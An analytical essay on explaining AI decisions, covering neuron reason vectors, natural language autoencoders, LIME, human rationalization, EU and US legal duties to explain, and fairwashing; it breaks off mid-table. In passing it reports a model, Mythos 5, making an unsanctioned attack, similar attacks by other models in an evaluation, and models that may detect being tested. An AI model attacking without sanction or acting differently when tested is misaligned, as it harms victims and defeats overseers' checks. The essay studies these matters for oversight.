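In an example with four reviews, two positive and two negative, all four start out equally likely. A neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on the positive reviews and 0 on both negative ones. These activations raise the odds of "positive" from 1 to (*e*² + *e*) / 2, or about 5, so the neuron supports that proposition with a strength of about 0.8. A neuron that was equally active on all four reviews would have a strength of 0. To interpret a group of neurons, the tester adds up their vectors.

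At this stage the strengths are only correlations. To test them, Hornischer and Leitgeb used a small language model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In its last layer they found the five positions that spoke most strongly for "positive". When the model had correctly classified a sentence as positive, they replaced each position's activation *a* with

*a*′ = *m* − 5*a*

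where *m* is its average. They also set the five positions that spoke most strongly against "positive" to their averages. The model's verdict flipped in 97.9% of cases. A similar change to the positions for "negative" flipped 98.6% of correct negative verdicts.

Damaging a network with only two possible verdicts could also flip its answer, but damage alone would be unlikely to push verdicts in both directions so reliably. A more demanding test used a network that recognises handwritten digits. Changing 20 neurons almost always stopped it from giving the correct digit. Attempts to make it give a particular wrong digit succeeded only about 60% of the time for most digits. The 60% figure is better evidence that the reasons vectors describe what the neurons do, because random damage would rarely produce the intended digit.

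The changes were also drastic. A position with an average activation of 1 and a current activation of 2 would go to −9, which may be far outside its normal range. Such a test shows that the position can control the verdict, but it is weaker evidence of how much the position contributes at its usual level. The last layer is very close to the output, so finding a position there that favours "positive" does not explain what in the review led to the verdict, much as finding that a loan officer was about to write "refused" does not explain why the loan was refused.

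Hornischer and Leitgeb also used reason strengths in training, so that each output neuron would count strongly in favour of its own digit. The success rate for steering the network to a chosen digit rose to between 60% and 80% for all ten digits. Both this network and an ordinarily trained one recognised more than 99% of normal digits. Under heavy noise designed to fool them, the network trained with reason strengths recognised 44.6% of digits and the ordinary one 27.1%.

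### Putting internal states into words

A reasons vector can measure support only for propositions that someone has thought to test. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce a description of an internal state in English without such a list. They consist of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations *h* from one layer and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own list *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, which the researchers measure as

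1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average state and E is the average over many states. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the verbaliser could develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries of text written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. Its fluency therefore comes from a separate part of the training and is not evidence that its descriptions are accurate.

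Šekrst and Geld argue that even an excellent reconstruction does not show that the description behind it is true. They imagine a description that first says apologetic words such as "sorry" activate a state, then says the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the state. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. The score measures whether a description picks out the right state, which a description can do even if it is wrong about what that state is.

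Results from the autoencoders' developers support the argument. They removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did the most damage on average, but removing false claims that were close to the topic did more than removing unrelated false ones. If only true claims helped reconstruction, removing a false claim of either kind would do no damage. The rate of invented details also stayed flat as training continued. These results concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. They do not cover claims about what the model is doing with the input, such as softening bad news, which a reconstruction of its reasons needs.

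The developers know this and recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods. In one case, the description of the model's state at a line break in a poem mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This tests the claim about a plan by its consequences, as the California swap tested the claim about Texas.

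Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are hardest to make where people most want them. Suppose a description says that a model believes it is being tested. The developers showed that the relevant measure rises and falls as expected when they make a test more or less realistic, but a state that registered only the typical formatting of tests would respond the same way. Using an autoencoder to settle whether Mythos 5 believed its victim was simulated would raise the same problem. A description that mentioned a simulation might identify a state that tracks simulated settings, without showing that the state was a belief or that it led to the attack.

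Their proposed remedy, which is practical, is for developers to report the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that says what the state does. To test a claim in the second part, developers could edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, they can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The autoencoder would still suggest reasons that nobody had thought of, which is its main advantage, and interventions would test them.

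### The evidence an explanation needs

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) sets a general standard for such claims, though it is about language models that explain human decisions. It separates three achievements that are easy to confuse: predicting what people choose, writing a plausible rationale for the choice, and correctly identifying what produced it. Accurate predictions are evidence of the first and readers' approval is evidence of the second, but the third needs separate evidence even when a model has achieved both.

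Wang asks authors to state what their explanation is about, such as a preference, a rule or the information a person used. Their evidence must suit the particular claim and distinguish the explanation from weaker rivals, and their conclusion must not go beyond the cases tested.

Wang illustrates this with people who turn down gambles. A language model might attribute their choices to loss aversion, which means that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. General caution about risk would often predict the same choices. To separate the two, a researcher can describe the same amounts of money in different ways:

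- A person receives €10 and may then take a gamble with equal chances of winning €20 and losing €10.
- A person chooses between €10 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of €30 and nothing.

The possible totals are the same in both cases, so someone who cares only about totals, however cautious, will choose the same way twice. Someone who counts losses two and a half times as heavily as gains will refuse the first gamble, since 20 is less than 2.5 × 10. They may well accept the second, which has no losses and pays €15 on average. If people's choices differ in this way, they support loss aversion over general caution as the explanation.

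The rivals Wang lists include a narrator that already knows the decision when it writes the reasons, and one that repeats familiar textbook theories. Both realistically describe how people and programs reconstruct AI decisions. The employee who explains a loan refusal knows the outcome and repeats what everyone believes about careful lenders. A tester can give the author a system whose workings the tester already knows and see whether the reconstruction recovers them, as Arcuschin and colleagues did when they planted biases for their program to find. The tester can also give the author a false outcome. If the employee can explain an approval that never happened as convincingly as the actual refusal, being convincing is no evidence that the explanation is right.

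When a language model explains a human decision, its reasoning text has to match both the model's own computation and the person's mind. A reconstruction of an AI decision is easier to test, because the tester can rerun and alter the system that made the decision. A lender with access to the model therefore has less excuse for accepting a plausible reconstruction without testing it.

The replay of the Mythos 5 incident continued a single transcript, so it provides very little evidence about how models behave in general. To study that, Järviniemi and colleagues built a separate evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through it. They found the same kind of unsanctioned attack in other models.

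## Whether an account known to be inaccurate can still explain

Any explanation simple enough for an applicant to follow will probably leave out or misdescribe something about the lender's model. Some critics conclude that post hoc explanations give people no real understanding. Defenders reply that scientists explain things with models they know to be false, and that people often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions.

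### The rationalization objection

Applied to surrogate models, the critics' argument has three premises:

1. The surrogate computes something different from the black-box model.
2. The surrogate sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both faults cannot give anyone significant understanding of the model.

Defenders of surrogate models accept that a surrogate computes its outputs differently from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it, because a surrogate has to be simpler than the model to be useful. They dispute only the claim that these differences prevent a surrogate from helping people understand the model.

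The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the argument more bluntly in 2019. Its central claim, quoted by Páez in *Axe the X in XAI*, is that "Explanations must be wrong." She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. She therefore wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use models simple enough to follow in the first place.

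This argument works well against a surrogate for a whole model. If a short list of rules matched the lender's model on every possible application, the lender could use the rules and discard the model. The argument works less well against explanations of single decisions, which can leave out most of a model and still be true. "The model would have accepted you at any address outside district N" can be exactly true of one refusal, but the lender could not replace its model with that statement.

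### Explaining with false models

Physics students learn the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T*:

*PV* = *nRT*

Here *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant. The law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false of every gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for both errors:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

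The constant *a* reflects the attraction between molecules, and *b* the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the corrected equation. In a half-litre container, it gives a pressure 25% higher. Someone who uses the ideal gas law for the large container still learns something true, that the size and attraction of the molecules hardly matter at that density.

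Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations idealizations. Some, like the ideal gas law, leave out things that make almost no difference. Others leave out things that do matter, so that a particular pattern is easier to see. For example, to explain why vampire bats feed unlucky neighbours, biologists use a model in which pairs of bats meet repeatedly, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but the model shows how a bat can benefit from sharing in the long run.

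Defenders of post hoc explanation regard surrogates as idealizations too, and LIME is a good test of the comparison. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the black-box model *b*, and fits a linear model *g* to the results by minimising

sum over the copies *z* of *w*(*z*) × (*b*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The weight *w*(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original input. LIME then reports the features that have the most influence in *g*. For a picture, it greys out everything else.

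LIME explains a neural network's outputs with a linear model, which works nothing like the network. Yet it revealed that one classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures, and people could then predict the classifier's mistakes on new pictures. A surrogate with both of the faults that critics identify can therefore give real understanding.

Not every surrogate does. The ideal gas law is useful because physicists know what it distorts and when the distortion matters. Suppose the lender's model estimates a 10% risk of default for anyone with debts of up to 30% of income. The estimate then rises by two percentage points for every extra point of debt, reaches 50% at debts of 50%, and stays there. The lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk of 30% or more, so the cut-off is debts of 40%. An applicant with debts of 60% asks for an explanation. If the altered copies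 are spread evenly and count equally, the fitted line depends on how far they range:

| Range of debts in the copies | Slope of the line | What the applicant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 65% | 0 | Debts make no difference |
| 30% to 90% | 0.52 points of risk per point of debt | Debts must fall below about 34% |

The narrow range gives the right answer for someone who can pay off only a little, but badly misleads someone who could clear the whole debt. The wide range gets the direction right but sets too strict a target. Someone who knows which range LIME used can allow for this. An applicant who hears only that debts were unimportant can't tell whether debts never matter or LIME didn't vary them enough. Páez adds that repeating the sampling can change which features LIME identifies, which suggests that its choice of copies affects the answer.

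### The careful officer as an idealization

An idealization therefore helps if its user knows what it distorts and the distortion doesn't affect the answer to the question at hand. The imagined loan officer fails this test as long as nobody has checked the employee's explanation, because the employee doesn't know whether the officer and the model use the same facts.

Suppose the lender then reruns the model and finds that it does respond to debts as the officer would, and ignores the district. The officer is still partly fictional, because the model has no wish to be repaid. That makes no difference to an applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help, but it could matter a great deal to one whose file contains an absurd clerical error. A careful officer would doubt that someone earning €30,000 owes €30 million and would phone the applicant, whereas the model would refuse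 the loan.

Many scientific idealizations are also unlikely to be taken literally because they are obviously false. Anyone who understands the ideal gas law knows that molecules have size, and nobody believes that a population of bats is infinite. But a careful loan officer is realistic, so the applicant has no warning that this one is fictional.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes much the same safeguards. Oh defends "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the explainer states. Oh requires users to know where an explanation departs from the truth and to test it against evidence. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than picking features at random, and some popular methods have failed to do better.

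The defence covers models that help scientists make discoveries, and it relies on distinguishing the natural phenomenon *f*, the model *h* that has learned to predict it, and the explanation *p*. In Oh's example, an explanation of a diagnostic model suggests hypotheses about a disease, which researchers check against medical evidence. If a hypothesis holds up, they have learned something about *f*, even if *p* was a poor description of *h*.

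In the loan case, *f* is how people come to default and *h* is the lender's model. The careful officer's reasoning may be an excellent guide to *f*, since high debts make default more likely. But the refused applicant is asking about *h*, and evidence about borrowers in general can't show what the model did with one application.

Oh also argues that a simple explanation of a model is no worse in principle than a simple model of the world, since both leave things out, as maps do. But a post hoc explanation approximates a model that is already an approximation of the world. If a model predicts default correctly for 80% of applicants and a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of them, the surrogate may be right for anywhere from 70% to 90% of applicants. Its fidelity to the model alone doesn't show how much anyone can learn from it about borrowers.

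### Understanding without scientific explanation

Páez accepts that false models can help people understand AI systems, but denies that they explain anything in the scientific sense. The argument is a reply to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks, however complex. In the best known of these accounts, by the philosopher Carl Hempel, an explanation is a valid argument from general laws *L* and particular facts *C* to the event *E*:

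*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ; *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ; therefore *E*

For an image classifier, Erasmus and colleagues treat the network's weights as the laws and the image's features as the particular facts, which together entail the label. Páez objects that the weights are not laws, because they describe one device built for one purpose, and Hempel required laws to be general. Hempel also had a statistical model of explanation, but Páez thinks it would explain a correct label only by the fact that the classifier is usually right, which its users already knew.

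Two of Páez's other objections are weaker. Páez argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, since many settings would produce equivalent models. This is a problem for an outsider who sees only the outputs, but a developer can read the weights from a file. Páez also regards talk of causes inside a network as an analogy, because the steps are mathematical. Yet swapping a network's "Texas" feature for a California one changed its answer, and that result is hard to describe without mentioning causes. Páez allows that a theory of causes based on what would have happened otherwise suits neural networks better than the theories Erasmus and colleagues chose.

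The strongest objection to calling surrogates explanations is that a scientific explanation has to be true. Páez recommends dropping the word "explanation" and asking instead whether people understand the system, which they show by using what they have learned to predict, repair or change its outputs. By that standard, a surrogate needs only to be "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. So far, Páez and those who treat surrogates as idealizations disagree only about whether to call them explanations. But Páez is less impressed by LIME, because a list of important features does not show how they are connected or why they matter.

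The proposed test of understanding is stricter than asking readers whether they found an explanation helpful. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rules helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice, but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. The employee's answer could easily have the same result, because the applicant can name debts as the reason but will wrongly predict that the model would accept them if they didn't have those debts.

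### People invent reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. They proposed that people often explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible. The employee did the same in naming debts.

In the best-known study, researchers in a shopping centre asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it. They gave various other reasons for their choices.

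Philosophers still disagree about what this shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to detect in the stockings case. A shopper may correctly report that the last pair seemed softer without knowing that its position made it seem so. No single shopper could have discovered the effect of position, which appeared only when the researchers compared many people's choices. But the shopper's correct report would still omit the factor that made the difference, as language models' explanations often do when researchers plant a cue.

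Experiments on "choice blindness" are harder to interpret so charitably. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes one by Johansson and colleagues. Participants saw two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made, so their explanations cannot have been accurate.

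### Whether machines face a double standard

In 2019, Zerilli and three colleagues used findings of this kind to argue that critics demand too much of machines. Zerilli's later argument from the intentional stance relies on the same comparison between machines and people. An applicant's clothes may influence a loan officer without the officer realising it. A judge can state how much weight each factor had in sentencing, but not how the judge's brain arrived at those weights. People nevertheless accept a brief statement of reasons for an important decision, without asking for a record of the decision-maker's brain activity.

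Zerilli and colleagues conclude that it is a double standard to demand an explanation of a machine's inner workings when reasons would be enough from a person. They think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would allow a stricter standard for machines if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

This is a good argument against requiring every lender to supply a complete trace that no applicant could read, but a much weaker defence of an explanation that nobody has tested. If loan officers also invent reasons, applicants may have grounds to trust officers less, but no new grounds to trust the employee's account of the model. The lender can also check that account by rerunning the model, which it can't do with an officer.

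The experiments show that people are often mistaken about their reasons. But as Peters also points out, it doesn't follow that human decisions are never more transparent than those of machines.

Oh makes a similar comparison with experts, whose attention often differs from the reasoning they report. People still trust experts because of their record of good decisions, and Oh thinks reliability can justify post hoc explanations in the same way. But a good record supports an expert's decisions, not necessarily the expert's account of how they were made. Predicting defaults well is a reason to use the lender's model. To trust the employee's explanations, we would need a separate record of how well those explanations predict what the model does.

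### Reasons that shape later decisions

Peters's main reply to the double-standard argument is that stating a reason changes how people behave afterwards, an effect philosophers call "mindshaping". An officer who cites high debts takes on the kind of commitment that Marchettoni describes, and other people will criticise her if she ignores high debts next time. She therefore has a motive to make her future decisions fit her explanation, even if it was wrong about the first decision.

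A program that explains a black-box model has no such effect. Peters imagines a model that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The model relies on ethnicity, but the explanation program cites age because the two are correlated in the records. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A human decision-maker who cited age would be under some pressure to start relying on age.

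Later choice-blindness experiments provide some support. When asked to choose between the same two faces again, participants whose choice had been switched chose the face they had defended over the one they had originally picked. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then told some of them that their positive rating applied to the opposite statement. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for the view they had supposedly expressed. The change in attitude persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

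These results show that defending a choice can make it last, but not that people go on using the reason they gave. Someone who praised a face for its smile and later chose it again may just have remembered the face. A stronger test would be whether smiles now influenced that person's choices between new faces.

Peters also infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons from the fact that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But an applicant who sees only one refusal can't notice that it is inconsistent with another. An officer can also cite debts in one case and income in the next, and so appear consistent while refusing everyone from the same neighbourhood.

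Even when mindshaping works, it doesn't make the explanation given to the first applicant accurate. Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change the cause of a past decision. If an officer refused an applicant because he disliked her neighbourhood but told her it was because of her debts, judging all later applicants by their debts would not make that explanation true.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives a broader account of why people invent reasons. Much human behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which can contain useful information that people have never put into words. On Cushman's theory, people extract this information by working out which beliefs and desires would have made their action rational, and then adopting them. For example, an infant may pull back from a high edge purely by instinct. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back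 because it believed heights are dangerous, it gains a true and useful belief from a false explanation.

Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" for this reason, and compares it to inverse planning. Rationalization can go wrong in individual cases. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more, although they had made no choice that contained information about Greece. In a commentary, Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate, not more.

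A lender could learn from its model in the way Cushman describes. If the model predicts defaults well and an employee works out that a careful officer would have worried about debts, the lender may improve its lending policy. As in Oh's scientific cases, though, the lesson is about the world, here borrowers, rather than the model. It is also only as good as the model's behaviour. If the model refuses people from district N because of a historical prejudice in its training data, an employee who rationalizes the refusals by looking for a sensible belief behind them may conclude that people from N are unreliable, which would turn a hidden bias into official policy.

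### Whether a model could hold itself to its reasons

Peters's contrast assumes that the program giving the explanation cannot influence the one making the decision. That assumption holds for LIME and the lender's scoring model, but not always for a language model, whose stated reasons can remain in the conversation and affect what it generates next.

The experiments by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues give only indirect evidence of such an effect. On some tasks, models' later answers fitted their revisions better when the earlier exchange was still in the context. But that exchange included the target answer, so the models may only have repeated it.

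A better test would use reasons rather than answers. A tester could keep an earlier refusal citing high debts in the model's context, then submit two new applications, one from an equally indebted applicant in another district and one from an applicant in the same district with few debts. If the stated reason governs the model's decisions, the model should refuse the first and accept the second. The tester should also run both applications without the earlier refusal, since the model might decide the same way without it. Repeating the test with a reason written by someone else would show whether the model gives any special weight to its own.

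Even if a model passed, its commitment would last only until the end of the conversation. Lenders normally process each application separately, so a model can weigh the same debts differently in two applications, as one did in the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues. If a human officer did this, an applicant could ask the officer to reconcile the two decisions.

Training could have a more lasting effect, but a model trained on its own explanations might only become better at writing them. Developers would have to train the decisions too, for example by minimising

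decision errors + λ × (share of cases in which changing only uncited facts changes the decision)

where λ sets the importance of keeping to the stated reasons. If the model cited only debts but changed its decision when the applicant moved out of N, it would incur a penalty. Developers would also have to limit how many facts it could cite, because a model that cited the whole file would never be penalised. The closest evidence so far, from the training reward that Mendi and Bent tried, is discouraging.

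Peters doubts that such feedback would be worth having. If the explanation determined the model's decisions, the lender could use the explanation without the model. Restricting a complex model might also make it less accurate. But the model would be redundant only if the stated reasons settled every case. If it were committed only to ignoring the district, the lender would still need it to weigh everything else. Jahn and colleagues designed a module of explicit reasons that works in a similar way.

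The lender can also meet Peters's condition without a change in how models work, by holding itself to the reasons it gives. If it tells applicants that its decisions depend on their debts and then finds that the model relies on their district, it can correct or replace the model so that the explanation is true for the next applicant. The applicant it has already refused still needs a different explanation and a new decision.

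## Justifying decisions, legal duties to explain, and misleading reconstructions

A lender that cannot explain how its model reached a refusal may still be able to show that the refusal was right. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that this kind of justification matters most to people affected by automated decisions. They say that an explanation needs motivating reasons, which post hoc methods are supposed to provide but cannot, while a justification needs only normative reasons. On their view, people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

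### Trusting a model without understanding it

Babic and colleagues first distinguish trust from understanding. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. That trust rests on clinical trials and the institutions that run and check them. Understanding isn't sufficient for trust either. Suppose a simple, transparent program ranks patients who need an organ by all the right factors, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less.

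Babic and colleagues draw their main comparison with courts. An American appeals judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion, not the motives behind them. The appeals judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but still asks only whether the stated reasons are sound. Babic and colleagues want people to review automated decisions in a similar way. They would not leave the review to a program, because data about what most people prefer can't settle what is right.

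In one example, a patient called Tom asks why a program placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would consider how badly he needs the transplant, how likely it is to succeed, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. It might also respect a rule that race must never count, whatever the consequences.

They then imagine an extreme queue. Fifty white patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health, fill the first 50 places. Fifty healthy black patients aged 21 to 30 fill the rest, with Tom in place 57. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this, but Babic and colleagues consider the defence that the program assigned places at random. A fair draw would put all the white patients first with a probability of

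1 / C(100, 50) ≈ 1 / 10²⁹

Tom would therefore need very strong evidence that the draw was fair, and that evidence would have to be about how the program worked.

Rational reconstruction suits this proposal well. The employee can offer the careful loan officer's reasoning as a defence of the refusal without suggesting that it describes the model. High debts are a reason to refuse a loan whether or not the model relied on them. If Graff is right that black-box models have no motivating reasons, normative reasons are also the only kind the employee could honestly give.

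### A defensible decision on a forbidden ground

The proposal has a problem when a good reason for a decision exists but the model used a bad one. For example, the lender's model refuses everyone from district N, including an applicant whose debts are 60% of income. A careful loan officer would also have refused this applicant, so the refusal is easy to defend on its merits. But the model would have refused the applicant even with no debts, which gives them good reason to complain of discrimination.

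Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals judge. A bribe matters because it bears on how the trial judge reached the decision, even if the written opinion is excellent. The rule against using race in the kidney queue also concerns how a decision is reached, so a program can break it and still produce a ranking that a fair doctor might have chosen.

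They allow a justification to rest on the process, the outcomes or both, and suspect that the right choice depends on context. But if the process matters, someone has to find out what it was. For example, if an opaque model contained the red sports car rule, its rankings would probably look fair, since few patients drive red sports cars. Reviewers who looked only at the overall pattern might approve the model, and patients would trust it because nobody had discovered the rule.

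Another example from Babic and colleagues points towards motivating reasons. They conclude that a parent who asks why a child threw a rock at a window wants a justification, not a description of the child's arm movements. But they phrase the parent's question as why the child thought it was acceptable, which asks for the child's own reason. If an older sister supplied a good reason that had never occurred to the child, the parent would still not have an answer.

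The comparison with courts has a similar weakness. The trial judge wrote the opinion under review and is responsible for it. The employee is more like a clerk writing an opinion for a judge who has announced only the verdict.

A weaker version of the proposal survives these objections. The lender can check for a forbidden ground by changing the district in the file and rerunning the model, without explaining the whole model. People could then reasonably trust a reliable and justifiable model that has passed such tests, but only with respect to the grounds tested.

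### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. Anyone who reconstructed the refusal from common sense would probably have assumed that her score was poor.

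The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because it would not be concise and intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

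A company can't withhold information from a customer simply by citing trade secrets. It has to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

An untested reconstruction does not meet this standard, because it describes what an imagined officer would do. The statement "the model would have accepted you outside district N" comes much closer, since it identifies the data and the effect of changing them. The lender could still use the careful officer to make an explanation easier to follow, but only if the model used each cited fact as the explanation describes, and high fidelity would not be enough to show that.

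The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation (European Commission, *Article 86*). It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR will often take precedence.

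Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. An amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but its text on EUR-Lex does not postpone Article 86 itself.

Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. Under another amended provision, if a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private lender that keeps its present model unchanged may therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR.

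Whether a reconstruction could satisfy Article 86 depends partly on who made the decision. If an officer weighed the applicant's debts and also looked at the model's score, the officer's reasons are among the main elements of the decision, but the officer would still have to explain the part the score played. If the officer just followed the score, an explanation about debts would misrepresent both the decision and the system's role in it.

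### Principal reasons in American law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Its official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose this, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

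The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a short list of factors is enough. The list doesn't need to include the goals and beliefs of an imagined loan officer. But if the model ignored debts and relied on the applicant's district, "excessive debts" would be the wrong reason to give, even if it sounds sensible. Naming the district would be accurate and might also alert the applicant to unlawful discrimination.

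Even an accurate list depends on a choice of comparison. The commentary accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons for a low credit score. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another with the average among all applicants. Suppose the points are as follows:

| Factor | This applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
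|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost 15 points on debts and 10 on income, so debts come first in the list of reasons. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 20 points on debts and 25 on income, so income comes first. Both lists describe the same scoring system correctly, but the comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time.

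### Whether people should have a right to an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether the law should require explanations. Karlan and Kugelberg argued against a general right to explanation in 2025, and Buijsman argued in favor of requiring explanations in 2026. Babic and colleagues would replace a right to an explanation with a right to a justification. They think this would force decision-makers to state a rationale that others can challenge, and would show respect for people who have been turned down. It could also lead a society to reconsider its rules.

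In one example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, in which case the hospital's justification would still hold. Or the hospital's measure of sickness may miss more cases among black patients, which could undermine the justification. The example shows how a justification can prompt people to look again at a policy, but someone would have to investigate how the measure works to tell which explanation is correct.

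Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for every output. Requiring one for each trade by a financial algorithm would make no sense, but a patient refused scarce medical care might have a right to one. For decisions in between, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal against a court's ruling. Babic and colleagues also recognise that an organisation could use justifications to placate people and suppress criticism.

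BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for a strong right to an explanation. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues that a right to complain is of little use to people who can't tell whether anyone has broken the rules. An explanation should help them spot wrong data, discrimination or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to the authorities. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons whenever they decline to explain.

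BEUC argues that the Court of Justice's standard for "meaningful" information should also apply to Article 86, because both rights exist to help people use their other rights. This is sensible, since an explanation that didn't have to match the decision would be a poor basis for a complaint. However, BEUC is a campaigning organisation, and the ruling was about the GDPR.

The two proposals suit different complaints. If an applicant thinks that refusing everyone with debts above 40% of income is too strict, the lender should justify the policy. If the file lists someone else's debts, the applicant needs to know which data the model used. An applicant from N who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the district affected the decision, which the lender can't show by defending the refusal on its merits.

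Individual explanations also protect poorly against small biases. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, religion shifted approval rates by a few percentage points. Nobody could have detected this from a single refusal, but an authority could by running many altered applications through the model. A right to an explanation therefore works best alongside such testing, especially when the company that wrote the explanation has something to hide.

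### Fairwashing

In 2019, *Fairwashing* showed that a company could use a program to find a misleading explanation for its model's decisions. In the paper's example, a company's black-box model treats two groups unequally, and some of the people affected, called the "suing group", demand an explanation. The company looks for a short list of if-then rules that gives nearly the same decisions as the model but appears fairer, then presents the list as the model's logic.

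The paper measures unfairness by the gap between two groups' chances of a favourable result:

unfairness = |P(favourable | group 1) − P(favourable | group 2)|

Its program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × errors + β × unfairness + λ × *K*

Here "errors" is the share of people for whom the list disagrees with the black-box model, *K* is the number of rules, and λ sets the penalty for long lists. The company chooses β according to how much it wants the explanation to look fair. Suppose one list has 5% errors and an unfairness of 0.12, while another of the same length has 9% errors and an unfairness of 0.06. Lower scores are better. At β = 0.1, the first list scores 0.057 and the second 0.087, so the first is better. At β = 0.5, the second is better, with 0.075 against 0.085.

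LaundryML doesn't stop at the best list. In the experiments it produced 50 for each setting, from which a company could pick the most convenient. The researchers considered only lists at most half as unfair as the black-box model, and chose the one with the highest fidelity. They did this with two well-known data sets:

| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
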